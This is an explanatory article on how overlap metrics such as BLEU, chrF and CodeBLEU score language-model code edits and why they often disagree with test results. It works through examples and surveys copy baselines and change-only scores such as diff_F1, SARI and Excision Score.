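# Why BLEU, chrF and CodeBLEU do not reliably show whether code edited by a language model passes its tests

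## How a code edit is scored by text overlap and by tests

People often ask large language models to change existing code, whether to fix a bug, add a feature or tidy up a function. In *Can It Edit?*, Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023) found that 831 of 4,188 chatbot conversations containing code, about a fifth, involved an edit. Anyone who builds or compares such models needs an automatic way to judge edits. One way is to run the edited code against tests, and another is to measure how closely its text matches an edit already known to be correct, but the two often disagree.

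Every edit task involves three texts. The original is the code before the edit. The reference edit is a correct edited version, usually written by a person. The candidate is the version that the model produced. An overlap score, such as BLEU, chrF or CodeBLEU, is a number computed from the candidate and the reference edit alone, and the original never enters the formula. As Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Excision Score*, point out, such a score cannot separate text that both versions merely inherited from the original from text that both changed in the same way. (Change-only scores, which take the original as a third input, try to repair this.)

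The original code below has a bug. The function takes a list of exam scores and returns the shares of fails, passes and distinctions. A score equal to the pass mark should count as a pass.

```python
def grade_shares(scores, pass_mark, top_mark):
    fails = 0
    passes = 0
    distinctions = 0
    for score in scores:
        if score < 0 or score > 100:
            continue
        if score >= top_mark:
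            distinctions += 1
        elif score > pass_mark:
            passes += 1
        else:
            fails += 1
    total = fails + passes + distinctions
    if total == 0:
        return 0, 0, 0
    return round(fails / total, 2), round(passes / total, 2), round(distinctions / total, 2)
```

The fault is in the line `elif score > pass_mark:`. A student who gets exactly the pass mark falls through to the last branch and fails. The reference edit replaces `>` with `>=`, which changes only one of the function's 100 tokens, counting each name, number and symbol as a token and ignoring line breaks and indentation.

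### BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues designed BLEU in 2002 to rate machine translation, and Maja Popović proposed chrF for the same purpose in 2015. In translation, the source text is in another language, so a system cannot score well by copying it.

BLEU counts n-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens. For each length n from 1 to 4 it asks what fraction of the candidate's n-grams also occur in the reference edit. Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, give this fraction, the clipped precision, in a form that amounts to:

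pₙ = (sum over the candidate's distinct n-grams of the smaller of two counts: occurrences in the candidate, occurrences in the reference edit) ÷ (number of n-grams in the candidate)

Clipping means taking the smaller of a token's counts in the candidate and the reference edit. Without it, a candidate could raise its score by repeating a token that the reference edit contains only once or twice.

Suppose the reference edit is the single line `total = total + price` and the candidate is `total = total + total`. Both have five tokens. The candidate contains `total` three times and the reference contains it twice, so clipping limits the matches for `total` to two. Adding `=` and `+` gives four matches out of five. Without clipping, all five tokens would match, and the wrong line would have perfect single-token precision. Three of the candidate's four token pairs match, since `+ total` does not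 appear in the reference. Two of its three triples and one of its two runs of four tokens also match.

The four fractions then go into a geometric mean, and a brevity penalty BP multiplies the result:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference edit, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the candidate's length and r the length of the reference edit

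In the example the lengths are equal, so BP is 1. The product of the four fractions is 0.2, and its fourth root is about 0.67, which many papers would multiply by 100 and report as 67. BLEU includes the brevity penalty because precision alone favors short output, since a candidate with only one correct fragment has perfect precision. With the penalty, a candidate of 80 tokens loses about 22% of its score against a reference edit of 100.

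One small term pulls a geometric mean down sharply, and a zero term makes it zero. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) gives the example of a seven-token line in which only the fourth token is wrong. Every run of four tokens in that line includes the fourth, so p₄ and BLEU are both zero, although six of the seven tokens are right. Implementations usually offer smoothing to avoid this, but scores computed with different smoothing are not quite comparable. The problem doesn't arise for a long function with one wrong token, because most runs of four don't include that token.

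BLEU can score a whole test set or a single edit. The original version pools the counts over the whole test set before dividing, which gives one number per model. To score a single edit, one treats it as a test set of its own. Evtikhiev and Sokolov warn that the average of these individual scores may not equal the pooled score.

### chrF

chrF works on characters. It drops the spaces and takes n-grams of 1 to 6 characters, so nobody has to decide how to split code into tokens, and a name that is nearly right earns partial credit. For each length it computes a precision (the share of the candidate's n-grams that the reference edit also has) and a recall (the share of the reference edit's n-grams that the candidate also has). It averages each over the six lengths to get P and R, and combines the two in an F-score:

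chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R), with β = 2 as the standard setting

The parameter β sets how much recall matters relative to precision, and at β = 2 recall matters more. A candidate with perfect precision that covers only half of the reference edit (P = 1, R = 0.5) gets 0.56. One that covers the whole reference edit but is half superfluous (P = 0.5, R = 1) gets 0.83. So chrF penalizes a model less for adding unrequested code than for leaving code out.

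When `total = total + total` is scored against `total = total + price`, precision and recall are equal because the two lines have the same number of characters. Both fall from 12/17 for single characters to 7/12 for runs of six. The chrF score is 0.65, close to the BLEU score of 0.67, and a reader can't tell from either score that the first line computes the wrong thing.

### CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, wanted a score that would take account of the ways in which code differs from prose. Their complaint about BLEU was that it can favor a candidate with many matching n-grams and a serious logical error. They also rejected exact match, the strictest alternative, because it gives no credit to a correct program written another way. CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four parts:

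CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × (keyword-weighted match) + γ × (syntax-tree match) + δ × (data-flow match)

- The BLEU part is ordinary BLEU over tokens.
- The keyword-weighted match is a clipped precision for single tokens, with the same brevity penalty, in which the language's reserved words (`if`, `return` and so on) weigh five times as much as other tokens.
- For the syntax-tree match, a parser turns each program into a tree that shows how its statements and expressions nest. The match is the share of the reference edit's subtrees that also occur in the candidate's tree. Ren and colleagues strip the leaves first, so variable names play no part.
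- For the data-flow match, each program becomes a graph whose links record where the value of each variable comes from. The match is the share of the reference edit's links that the candidate also has. Variables get neutral names in order of appearance, so a consistent renaming costs nothing here either.

Ren and colleagues construct an example of the kind of error that the data-flow part of CodeBLEU is meant to catch. A function should return the mean of an array, and the reference returns `y` while the candidate returns `x`. The candidate returns the wrong value, yet it scores 95.47 out of 100 on BLEU and 100 on the syntax-tree match. Its data-flow graph does differ from the reference's, because the returned value has a different source.

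In another of their examples, a short candidate function contains four errors: a wrong type, a wrong variable name, a constant of the wrong type and a missing closing brace. Its BLEU score is 75.43 and its keyword-weighted match is 74.91. It has 13 of the reference's 21 subtrees (61.90) and 2 of its 3 data-flow links (66.67). With each of these four scores weighted 0.25, CodeBLEU is 69.73.

Ren and colleagues tested seven weight settings against human ratings and recommended 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 instead of equal weights. This puts most of the weight on the tree and the data flow. Evtikhiev and Sokolov use that version. A CodeBLEU score therefore means little unless the reader knows its weights. The tree and data-flow parts behave like recall because their formulas divide by what the reference edit contains, so extra code in the candidate doesn't lower them.

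BLEU, chrF and CodeBLEU only compare the candidate edit with the reference edit. CodeBLEU compares more aspects of the two programs than the other two scores do, but it doesn't run either program.

### Tests and the pass rate

A test calls the code with a chosen input and checks the result. A candidate passes a test suite if it passes every test in it. For the grading function, one test might call `grade_shares([40, 60], 50, 70)` and expect half fails and half passes, which the buggy original reports correctly. Another might call `grade_shares([50], 50, 70)` and expect a single pass, but the original reports a fail. A suite without the second kind of test would miss the bug, so passing a suite shows only that the code gives the expected results for the inputs tested.

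The tests don't depend on wording, so a candidate that rewrites the function from scratch passes if it returns the right values.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made the measure pass@k standard for generated code. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes every test. To estimate it they draw n attempts per problem, count the number c that pass, and average this quantity over the problems:

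1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k attempts contains only failures. For k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n, the share of attempts that pass all the tests, which is called the pass rate or pass@1. A candidate that fails one test out of eight counts the same as one that crashes on the first line.

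### Two benchmarks for code edits

Comparing overlap scores with test results requires tasks that each include the original code, a reference edit and a test suite. The two most relevant sets of such tasks differ considerably in how much of the code has to change.

*OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced HumanEvalFix. It builds on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. One member of the OctoPack team put a bug into the correct solution of each problem in six languages (Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, C++ and Rust), producing 984 buggy snippets. Each snippet still runs but fails at least one test. Of the 164 problems, 33 have missing logic, 31 have excess logic, and the other 100 use a wrong value, operator, variable or function. Of these 100, 25 use a wrong operator, and the grading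 function above would belong with them.

The model receives the buggy function and the tests, and must return a fixed version. The functions are short, with the Python solutions averaging 181 characters. Gruzinov and colleagues put the average reference edit at about 5% of the code. They measured this by edit distance, which is the number of small insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, scaled by length.

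The required edits were small, but the models of 2023 often failed to make them. GPT-4 had the highest pass rate that Muennighoff and colleagues measured, averaging 47.8% over the six languages. A common failure was to return the buggy function unchanged. The copy baseline is the overlap score of this unchanged copy, which has a pass rate of zero by construction.

CanItEdit, the benchmark from Cassano and colleagues, is closer to what people ask of a coding assistant. It has 105 Python programs, each with two versions of an instruction. The "descriptive" version spells out what to do, and the "lazy" version is a short request like one a hurried user would type. A third of the tasks involve fixing errors, a third improving existing features, and a third adapting the code to new requirements. In one task, the model is given a class that represents the four rotations of a square and has to produce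 the eight-rotation version, which means changing the class name, description, size and list of angles together.

Eight experienced Python programmers wrote the tasks. The programs average 42.5 lines before the edit and 49.8 after. According to Gruzinov and colleagues, the reference edits change about 21% of the code, and many of them insert new lines. The tests are hidden from the model and are stricter than most. An automated check made sure that each suite executes every line, that the reference edit passes every test, and that the original code fails at least one.

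### Correlation between a score and a pass

Suppose a model has produced a few thousand candidates for one of these benchmarks, and each has an overlap score and a test result. The usual way to ask whether the score follows the tests is to write 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail and compute the Pearson correlation r between the two columns. With a 0/1 column the formula simplifies to:

r = (M₁ − M₀) ÷ s × √(p × (1 − p))

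M₁ is the average score of the candidates that passed, M₀ is the average score of those that failed, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the share of candidates that passed. The correlation is the difference between the two averages, divided by s and multiplied by a factor that is at most one half.

In an illustrative sample of four candidate edits, two pass their tests and two fail. The passing edits are a small fix that scores 0.98 and a correct rewrite that scores 0.90, while both failing edits score 0.96. The mean score is 0.94 for passes and 0.96 for fails, the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.03, and the correlation (r) between score and passing is −0.33. In this sample, a higher score goes with a lower chance of passing, even though every score is at least 0.90.

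A correlation of 0 means that passing and failing candidates have the same average score. A correlation of 1 would require all passing candidates to share one score and all failing ones to share a lower one, and no overlap score comes close to this. Values in between are easy to overinterpret. In the HumanEvalFix experiment of Gruzinov and colleagues, 45% of the candidates passed, and at that rate an r of 0.5 means that the two averages lie about one standard deviation apart. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, a randomly chosen passing candidate outscores a randomly chosen failing one roughly four times in five. A score with this correlation is informative, but it is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a particular edit.

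Gruzinov and colleagues note that stretching or shifting the scale of a score leaves the correlation r unchanged. A score whose values all fall between 0.9 and 1 can therefore, in principle, correlate with tests as well as one that uses the whole range, and rescaling a score that correlates badly won't improve its correlation.

The correlation also depends on what counts as a data point. An edit-level correlation treats each candidate as one point and shows whether the score separates good edits from bad ones. A model-level correlation averages the scores and the test results separately for each model, so each model is one point, and shows whether the score ranks models correctly. With nine models and thousands of candidates, an edit-level correlation has thousands of points and a model-level correlation has nine.

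## The view that unchanged text swamps the score

Most edits leave most of a program unchanged. The candidate and the reference edit both contain this unchanged text, whether or not the model did anything useful. Gruzinov and colleagues argue that the shared text accounts for nearly all of an overlap score, and that BLEU, chrF and similar scores are therefore unfit for judging edits.

### Why a wrong edit can score close to 1

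The argument for this view starts from an original that consists of a long text X followed by a short piece Y. The correct edit replaces Y with Z, but the model replaces it with W, which has nothing in common with Z. Y, Z and W are each l tokens long. The model has failed to make the only change the task asked for, yet its output still shares all of X with the reference edit.

A run of n tokens in the candidate can fail to match only if it includes part of W, and there are l such runs. With |X| for the length of X in tokens, each precision therefore satisfies

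pₙ ≥ 1 − l ÷ (|X| + l − n + 1)

If X grows while l stays fixed, the fraction shrinks towards zero and all four precisions approach 1. The candidate is as long as the reference edit, so there is no brevity penalty and BLEU also approaches 1. So do chrF, whose precision and recall are fractions of the same kind, and ROUGE, a family of overlap scores for summaries. Edit similarity is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. Here it equals 1 − l/(|X| + l), which also approaches 1.

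A stronger version of the argument doesn't depend on how high the scores are, so it applies even if 0.99 for a bad edit is harmless because good edits get 0.995. Gruzinov and colleagues hold that a system which returns its input unchanged should get zero, and no formula that leaves out the original can guarantee this. Suppose a candidate differs from the reference edit in one token out of 100. The model did nothing if the original was identical to the candidate, and wrote 99 correct tokens if the original was an empty function, but BLEU is the same in both cases.

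### The untouched original of the grading function

The buggy `grade_shares` function has 100 tokens, and one of them is wrong: a `>` where the reference edit has `>=`. Suppose a model returns the function unchanged. In a text of N tokens with one wrong token away from the ends, n of the N − n + 1 runs of length n include the wrong token, so

pₙ = (N − n + 1 − n) ÷ (N − n + 1)

For N = 100, this gives precisions of 0.990, 0.980, 0.969 and 0.959 for runs of 1 to 4 tokens, and BLEU is about 0.974. The code still fails every student who scores exactly the pass mark. The same mistake would lower BLEU to 0.66 in a line of 10 tokens, and BLEU would be 0.997 in a file of 1,000 tokens. In longer texts, each isolated wrong token lowers BLEU by roughly 2.5/N, because it spoils one run of length 1, two of length 2, three of length 3 and four of length 4, an average of 2.5.

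chrF is higher still. Without spaces and line breaks the original has 322 characters and the reference edit has 323, the extra one being the missing `=`. The only runs in the original that don't match are those that cross the gap where the `=` belongs. There are none of length 1 and five of length 6. Precision averages 0.992 and recall 0.989, so chrF is 0.990.

CodeBLEU does no better, although Ren and colleagues designed it to catch logical errors. Its syntax-tree match ignores the tree's leaves, which include operators, so the copy gets a perfect score on that component. The data-flow match is also perfect, because replacing `>=` with `>` doesn't change where any variable gets its value. The copy's overall CodeBLEU score is about 0.992 with equal weights and 0.997 with the weights that Ren and colleagues recommend.

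Changing only the faulty line gives some other candidates to compare with the copy:

| Line in the candidate | What the function does | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| `elif score > pass_mark:` (untouched) | fails students on the pass mark | 0.974 |
| `elif score < pass_mark:` | swaps passes and fails | 0.974 |
| `elif not score < pass_mark:` | works correctly | 0.957 |
| `elif score >= pass_mark:` (reference edit) | works correctly | 1 |

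An edit that makes the bug much worse ties with doing nothing, and a correct fix with a clumsier condition comes last.

Bugs this small are common in benchmarks. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) built 400 repair tasks for *When Models Edit Too Much* by injecting bugs into working Python functions. Changing one token fixes 50.2% of the bugs, and changing at most two fixes 91.8%. But those bugs are artificial, and developers' changes tend to be larger, so an unchanged copy of real code usually scores lower than 0.97. It may still score higher than the models' edits.

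### Copy baselines since 2020

People who study text editing noticed the problem before most people who study code. *Learning to Update Natural Language Comments Based on Code Changes* (Panthaplackel, Nie and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work on text simplification, grammar correction and style transfer in which a system that copied its input often got a high BLEU score. The paper's own task was to revise the comment above a Java method after the method had changed. One baseline was a simple rule that swaps in the new return type if the comment mentions the old one and adds a remark about null values if the code has gained a null check. The rule left 66% of the comments unchanged and still got a BLEU score of 51.2. The best trained model left only 9% unchanged and got a BLEU score of 50.7, which was not significantly different from the rule's score. The trained model was clearly better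 by other measures. It matched the reference comment exactly in 18.4% of cases, compared with 13.7% for the rule, and programmers picked its suggestions more often (30.2% compared with 18.4%).

*CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of benchmarks for code models, reports a "naive" score for repairing Java functions, obtained by submitting the buggy code as the repair. On functions of up to 50 tokens, the naive BLEU score is higher than every model's. On functions of 50 to 100 tokens, only CodeBERT beats the naive score, by 0.16 points on a 100-point scale. In the collection's task of translating between Java and C#, copying the input scores below 19, while CodeBERT scores 72 to 80. Both tasks use the same BLEU formula, but the input in the repair task already contains more of the right answer. The contrast is good evidence for the explanation that Gruzinov and colleagues give.

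Logan, Passos and colleagues (2021), in *FRUIT*, found the same with ROUGE when models had to update Wikipedia introductions with new facts. Copying the old introduction scored 78.1 for single words in their results table (the paper's text gives 77.4), while T5-Large, a general-purpose model that retypes the whole introduction, scored 57.0. Their own system, EDIT5, scored 78.6. It outputs a short marker in place of each sentence it keeps, so it can't garble unchanged text, which probably explains part of its large lead over T5. When they compared only the updated sentences, the copy scored zero and the large version of EDIT5 scored 46.3.

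Copying the input unchanged doesn't always get the highest BLEU score. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022) tested models on revising a few lines of code in response to a reviewer's comment. A copy scored 58.75, well below the three trained models, and BLEU ranked those models in the same order as exact match did. This fits the view that unchanged text swamps the score, because a few lines contain less unchanged text than a whole function does. It also shows that BLEU can be informative about edits when the changed part is large enough.

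| Work | What the model edits | Score | Copy | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panthaplackel and colleagues | comments on Java methods | BLEU | 46.2 | 10.5 to 50.7 |
| *CodeXGLUE* | Java functions, up to 50 tokens | BLEU | 78.1 | 76.8 to 77.4 |
| *CodeXGLUE* | Java functions, 50 to 100 tokens | BLEU | 90.9 | 72.1 to 91.1 |
| Logan and colleagues | Wikipedia introductions | ROUGE | 78.1 | 57.0 to 78.6 |
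| *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* | a few lines under review | BLEU | 58.8 | 77.0 to 82.6 |

Many researchers responded by treating exact match as the main result. *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation* (2022) reports a median CodeBLEU above 0.80 for models that reproduced the reference edit only about 5% of the time on one task and 14% on another. It warns that a model that changed nothing would probably score high too, and that there is no agreed standard for a good CodeBLEU score. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair through Fine-tuning and Prompt Engineering* (2023) and *Model-Agnostic Syntactical Information for Pre-Trained Programming Language Models* (2023) both give the naive copy, which returns the input unchanged, as a reason not to rely on BLEU alone.

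Exact match has the opposite fault, because it can reject valid edits. In *Using Pre-Trained Models*, three of the researchers read 100 non-matching outputs with the highest model confidence from the task with a 14% match rate. They judged 62 to be valid ways of doing what the reviewer had asked.

*Generation-based Code Review Automation* (2023) instead makes the copy the zero point of the scale. Its score, Edit Progress, uses the edit distance in tokens:

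Edit Progress = (distance from original to reference edit − distance from candidate to reference edit) ÷ distance from original to reference edit

If the original is four token edits away from the reference edit and the candidate is three away, the progress is 25%. A copy gets 0, and a candidate further away than the original gets a negative score. On one dataset of 14,750 test cases, the model with the most exact matches (13.9%) had an average Edit Progress of −71.5%. By this measure, its output was on average worse than leaving the code unchanged. That is probably too harsh, because scores have no lower limit and a few long, garbled outputs can pull the average far down. Edit Progress can also penalize correct code. The fix `elif not score < pass_mark:` is two token edits away from the reference edit, while the buggy original is one away, so the fix scores −100%.

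A survey of the field, *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), found only one paper that had used Edit Progress for code. The survey recommends keeping exact match as the main measure and considering a measure of partial progress alongside it.

### Copies of vulnerable code

Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent case in *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*. They had three open models try to repair 203 C and C++ functions with known security flaws, 29 for each of seven kinds of weakness. The functions came from Big-Vul, a dataset that pairs such functions with the developers' fixes. The models were CodeGen, with 350 million parameters, and two versions of DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion. Each model made five attempts per function with each of three prompt styles, which gave 3,045 patches per model.

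They mainly examined the compile rate, the share of patches that compile, which researchers often report when a dataset has no tests. They also checked the usual fallback, CodeBLEU against the developer's fix, by scoring the unchanged vulnerable function. It scored 0.775, while the best model scored 0.675, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper limit was 0.699.

An unedited copy scores 0.775, far below the maximum, so the developers' fixes must have changed a good deal more than one token. The models scored lower than the copy largely because they failed to reproduce code that needed no change. In a side experiment on 70 of the functions, Nepal and colleagues raised the limit on output length from 256 to 512 tokens. For the largest model, the share of outputs that were cut off fell from 47.7% to 17.8%, and CodeBLEU rose from 0.574 to 0.697. Nepal and colleagues count this as a real improvement,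 which is fair because an incomplete function is useless. But a model that only copied its input would gain from the higher limit in the same way.

They then tried a score that compares only the edits, called diff_F1. It works in these steps:

- A line-by-line comparison of the original with the developer's fix gives the lines that the developer removed and the lines that the developer added.
- The same comparison of the original with the model's patch gives the lines that the model removed and added.
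- The added lines of developer and model become two bags of tokens, and their F₁ is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total number of tokens in both bags. The removed lines get an F₁ in the same way.
- diff_F1 is the average of the two. If the developer only added lines or only removed them, just that side counts.

A copy adds and removes nothing, so it scores exactly zero. The order of the models also reverses:

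| Output | CodeBLEU | diff_F1 | diff_F1 without unchanged patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the vulnerable function | 0.775 | 0.000 | |
| CodeGen, 350M | 0.463 | 0.281 | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | 0.662 | 0.235 | 0.305 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 0.675 | 0.211 | 0.276 |

Most of the reversal comes from patches that left the input unchanged, shown in the last column. The two DeepSeek models returned the input unchanged in 26% and 27% of their patches, and CodeGen did so in 7%. Without those patches, the three models are close together. The differences in diff_F1 therefore mainly reflect how often each model made no change, and are not evidence that the smallest model was the best at repairs.

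diff_F1 also gives credit for deleting code. Nepal and colleagues replaced the body of each of the 203 functions with a line that returns 0, and these stubs averaged 0.222, slightly more than the largest model. An empty body with a placeholder comment averaged 0.175. The likely reason is that a patch which removes nearly everything also removes the lines that the developer removed, though Nepal and colleagues did not test this separately. Switching off the whole function with the preprocessor directive `#if 0` averaged only 0.027, which fits, because it leaves all the old lines in place.

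Another weakness of diff_F1 is that it leaves out the rest of the function but still counts the unchanged text within a changed line, which can be most of the line. In the grading function, the edit to `elif score < pass_mark:` swaps passes and fails. It removes the same line as the reference edit and shares four tokens with the line that the reference edit adds. Its diff_F1 is 0.86, higher than the 0.83 for the correct `elif not score < pass_mark:`.

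Nepal and colleagues present diff_F1 as a lightweight screen for patches that do nothing and don't claim that it measures the quality of a repair. They ran no tests or exploits, so the study can't show which of the 9,135 patches removed a vulnerability, and they did not compare diff_F1 with human ratings. The models were also very weak. At most 5.5% of any model's patches compiled, although Nepal and colleagues attribute about 64% of the failures to missing project context, return types that the dataset had stripped from the functions, and their own compiler setup, rather than to the models. A model that usually finds the right fix would easily beat an unchanged copy of the original code on CodeBLEU. The study is therefore solid evidence that CodeBLEU can score unchanged code above an attempted repair, but only weak evidence about how it would rank good models.

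### When unchanged text does harm

High scores alone can't explain a poor correlation with tests, which limits the argument of Gruzinov and colleagues. If every task had the same amount of unchanged text, that text would squeeze all the scores towards 1 by about the same factor. Rescaling a score doesn't change its correlation with tests, so the correlation would hardly change.

The harm comes when the amount of unchanged text varies between tasks. Suppose that passing edits differ from the reference edit in two scattered tokens and failing edits in four. At a cost of 2.5/N per token, BLEU is then roughly:

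| | Passing edit | Failing edit |
|---|---|---|
| Function of 50 tokens | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Function of 500 tokens | 0.99 | 0.98 |

If both functions had 50 tokens, or both had 500, the correlation between score and passing would be 1. With one of each length, it is 0.36. The failing edit to the long function scores higher than the passing edit to the short one, so no single cutoff separates passing edits from failing ones.

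Real results have the same pattern. In *CodeXGLUE*, CodeBERT repairs 16.4% of the shorter Java functions exactly as the developer did and only 5.2% of the longer ones, yet its BLEU score is higher on the longer ones (91.1 versus 77.4). Gruzinov and colleagues deliberately added shared text of random length to each task, and most overlap scores then followed the test results less closely.

Unchanged text is less of a problem for average scores, because all the models in a comparison usually face the same tasks and so share the same unchanged text. But a wrong token lowers the score of a 50-token function ten times as much as that of a 500-token function, so errors in short functions affect the average more.

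The argument explains less about how the scores rank candidates for the same task. In the grading function, the unedited code outscores the correct `elif not score < pass_mark:` because it is closer to the reference edit, and it would do so even if the function were ten times as long or a third as long. Scores that use the original code also misrank candidates. Edit Progress still ranks the unedited code above this fix, and diff_F1 gives the unedited code zero but ranks the edit that swaps passes and fails above the fix. All of these scores misrank candidates because they measure closeness to one particular solution.

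Copies of the original code are a separate problem. The models that Muennighoff and colleagues tested often failed by returning the buggy function unchanged, and the larger models in the vulnerability study did so in about a quarter of their patches. Every such copy fails its tests but scores near the top of the scale. This raises the average score of the failing candidates and lowers the correlation, even if all the functions are equally long. A score that takes the original into account can give all of these copies a zero.

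## Scores that compare only the changes

Several change-only scores exist, and they isolate the change in different ways. Before proposing their own, Gruzinov and colleagues set out five requirements for any score of this kind:

1. If the candidate and the reference edit make the same change, the score should go up. This includes deleting the same text.
2. If they make different changes, it should go down.
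3. Text that all three versions share should have no effect. In particular, a copy of the original should get zero.
4. The same candidate and reference edit should score higher if the original was further from both, because the two edits then agree on more changes. (The paper's formula has the inequality the other way round, but its explanation only makes sense in this direction.)
5. Differences that don't affect meaning, such as putting the same new function elsewhere in the file, should cost nothing.

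No score can fully meet the fifth requirement, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. A score can only allow for a known list of harmless differences. For larger differences, such as two different sorting algorithms, Gruzinov and colleagues suggest supplying several reference edits.

BLEU, chrF and CodeBLEU fail the third and fourth requirements, since the original isn't in their formulas.

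### Deleting the shared text and then using BLEU

The obvious fix is to delete the longest common subsequence (LCS) of all three texts and run BLEU on the rest. The LCS is the longest series of tokens that appears in all three in the same order, with or without other tokens in between.

Comparing only the changed lines in the two edited versions makes the score independent of unchanged text, but it ignores agreement on deletions. Suppose the task is to remove a debugging line and rewrite the return statement. The candidate removes the right line but writes a return statement that has nothing in common with the reference's. The removed line is in neither edited version, so BLEU compares only the two return statements and gives zero. If the task is only to delete a line, BLEU has no text to compare, even when the candidate is correct.

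Deleting the shared text also joins tokens that were not adjacent. In the grading function from earlier, the correct fix `elif not score < pass_mark:` differs from the original in `not` and `<`. Deleting `score` leaves the pair `not <`, which appears in neither program. Another edit that added `not` and `<` in unrelated places could produce the same pair and get credit for it.

### DiffBLEU

DiffBLEU keeps the deletions by comparing two diffs. A diff lists the changes between two files line by line, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one.

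DiffBLEU = BLEU(diff from original to reference edit, diff from original to candidate)

After finding that plain BLEU gave overly high scores, Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues (2023) used DiffBLEU in *CodePlan* to evaluate a system that has GPT-4 carry a change through a whole code repository. *NoFunEval* (2024) adopted DiffBLEU for a benchmark that draws partly on mobile apps and other full applications, where setting up an environment to run every example would take too much work.

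Unchanged lines don't appear in the diffs if one leaves out the few that diff tools often print for context. But Gruzinov and colleagues find two faults with comparing diffs, both caused by putting removed and added lines into one text.

First, an inserted word can match a deleted one. Say the task is to change `debug = False` to `debug = True`, but the candidate changes `cache = True` to `cache = False`. Counting the plus and minus signs, six of the eight tokens in the candidate's diff also occur in the reference diff. The `True` that the candidate deleted matches the `True` it should have inserted, and the `False` it inserted matches the `False` it should have deleted.

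DiffBLEU also gives too much credit for deleting the same code as the reference. Suppose the candidate and reference edits both replace the same line of 20 tokens with a new line of 5, and the new lines share no tokens. The diffs are 27 tokens long and the first 22 are identical, so the four precisions are 22/27, 21/26, 20/25 and 19/24. DiffBLEU is 0.80, although the candidate matches the reference only in which line it replaces.

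The name DiffBLEU also covers several different formulas. *HyperEdit* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) defines "Diff-BLEU" as BLEU on inserted and replacement text only, so deletions don't count. The best system in that paper scores 0.17 on code edits. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing security flaws, uses a third version to detect patches that a model has memorized. It applies the two n-gram parts of CodeBLEU to the diffs, and the syntax-tree and data-flow parts to the code around them. DiffBLEU scores from these papers can't be compared with each other. The problem extends beyond DiffBLEU. In the survey *Previously on... Automating Code Review*, 22 of the 48 combinations of task and metric appeared only in the paper that introduced them.

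### SARI

Xu and colleagues designed SARI in 2016 for text simplification, where a system rewrites a sentence in plainer words and often leaves much of it alone. It sorts n-grams by what happened to them and scores each group separately:

SARI = (F_add + F_keep + P_del) ÷ 3

- F_add is about n-grams that the candidate has and the original lacks. Precision is the share of these that the reference edit also added, recall is the share of the reference edit's additions that the candidate made, and F_add is their F₁.
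- F_keep is the same calculation for n-grams of the original that survive.
- P_del is the share of the candidate's deletions that the reference edit also made. It has no recall part, so a candidate that deletes one right token out of ten gets full marks here.

Each of the score's three terms is an average over n-grams of 1 to 4 tokens. Additions and deletions have separate terms, so an inserted token can't match a deleted one, and agreement on deletions can add at most a third of the total.

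SARI's weak point is the F_keep term. When most of the text should stay unchanged, nearly every candidate keeps nearly everything it should, so F_keep stays close to 1. A copy of the input adds and deletes nothing, but its F_keep can still be almost 1, which gives it an overall score of up to one third. The untouched grading function, for example, scores about 0.33. Candidates that leave most of the text alone therefore differ in only the other two terms, and their SARI scores fall in roughly the upper two thirds of the scale.

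Some recent work on editing models still reports SARI. *Directional Diffusion-Style Code Editing Pre-training* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports it alongside exact match, BLEU and CodeBLEU, on the grounds that it checks the edit operations as well as the similarity of the output. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) uses it in a side test on 64 edits to Wikipedia sentences. Telling the model where to edit, rather than having it predict the location, raised SARI from 0.437 to 0.597 and a separate F₁ for the edits from 0.376 to 0.927. A saturated "keep" term would narrow SARI's range and could explain its smaller rise, but 64 examples are too few to establish the cause.

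SARI scores also depend on the software used to compute them. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports that the Hugging Face version gives significantly different scores from the original program for some passages. The track's organizers used the original, the only version they knew had been checked against human judgments.

### Excision Score

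Excision Score, the proposal of Gruzinov and colleagues, combines the two previous ideas. It deletes the shared text and then applies SARI, where the naive method applied BLEU:

ES = SARI(original without L, reference edit without L, candidate without L), where L is the LCS of all three

1. Split the three texts into lines or tokens. (In their experiments, Gruzinov and colleagues first removed comments, which don't affect what the code does.)
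2. Find L and delete it from each text, leaving the regions where at least one version differs.
3. Count the n-grams inside each region, and skip any that would run across a join between regions. This avoids false pairs such as `not <`.
4. Compute SARI from these counts.

For a small example, take a function that should return the area of a rectangle:

| Version | Code | After deleting L |
|---|---|---|
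| Original | `return width + height - border` | `+ - border` |
| Reference edit | `return width * height` | `*` |
| Candidate | `return width * height - border` | `* - border` |

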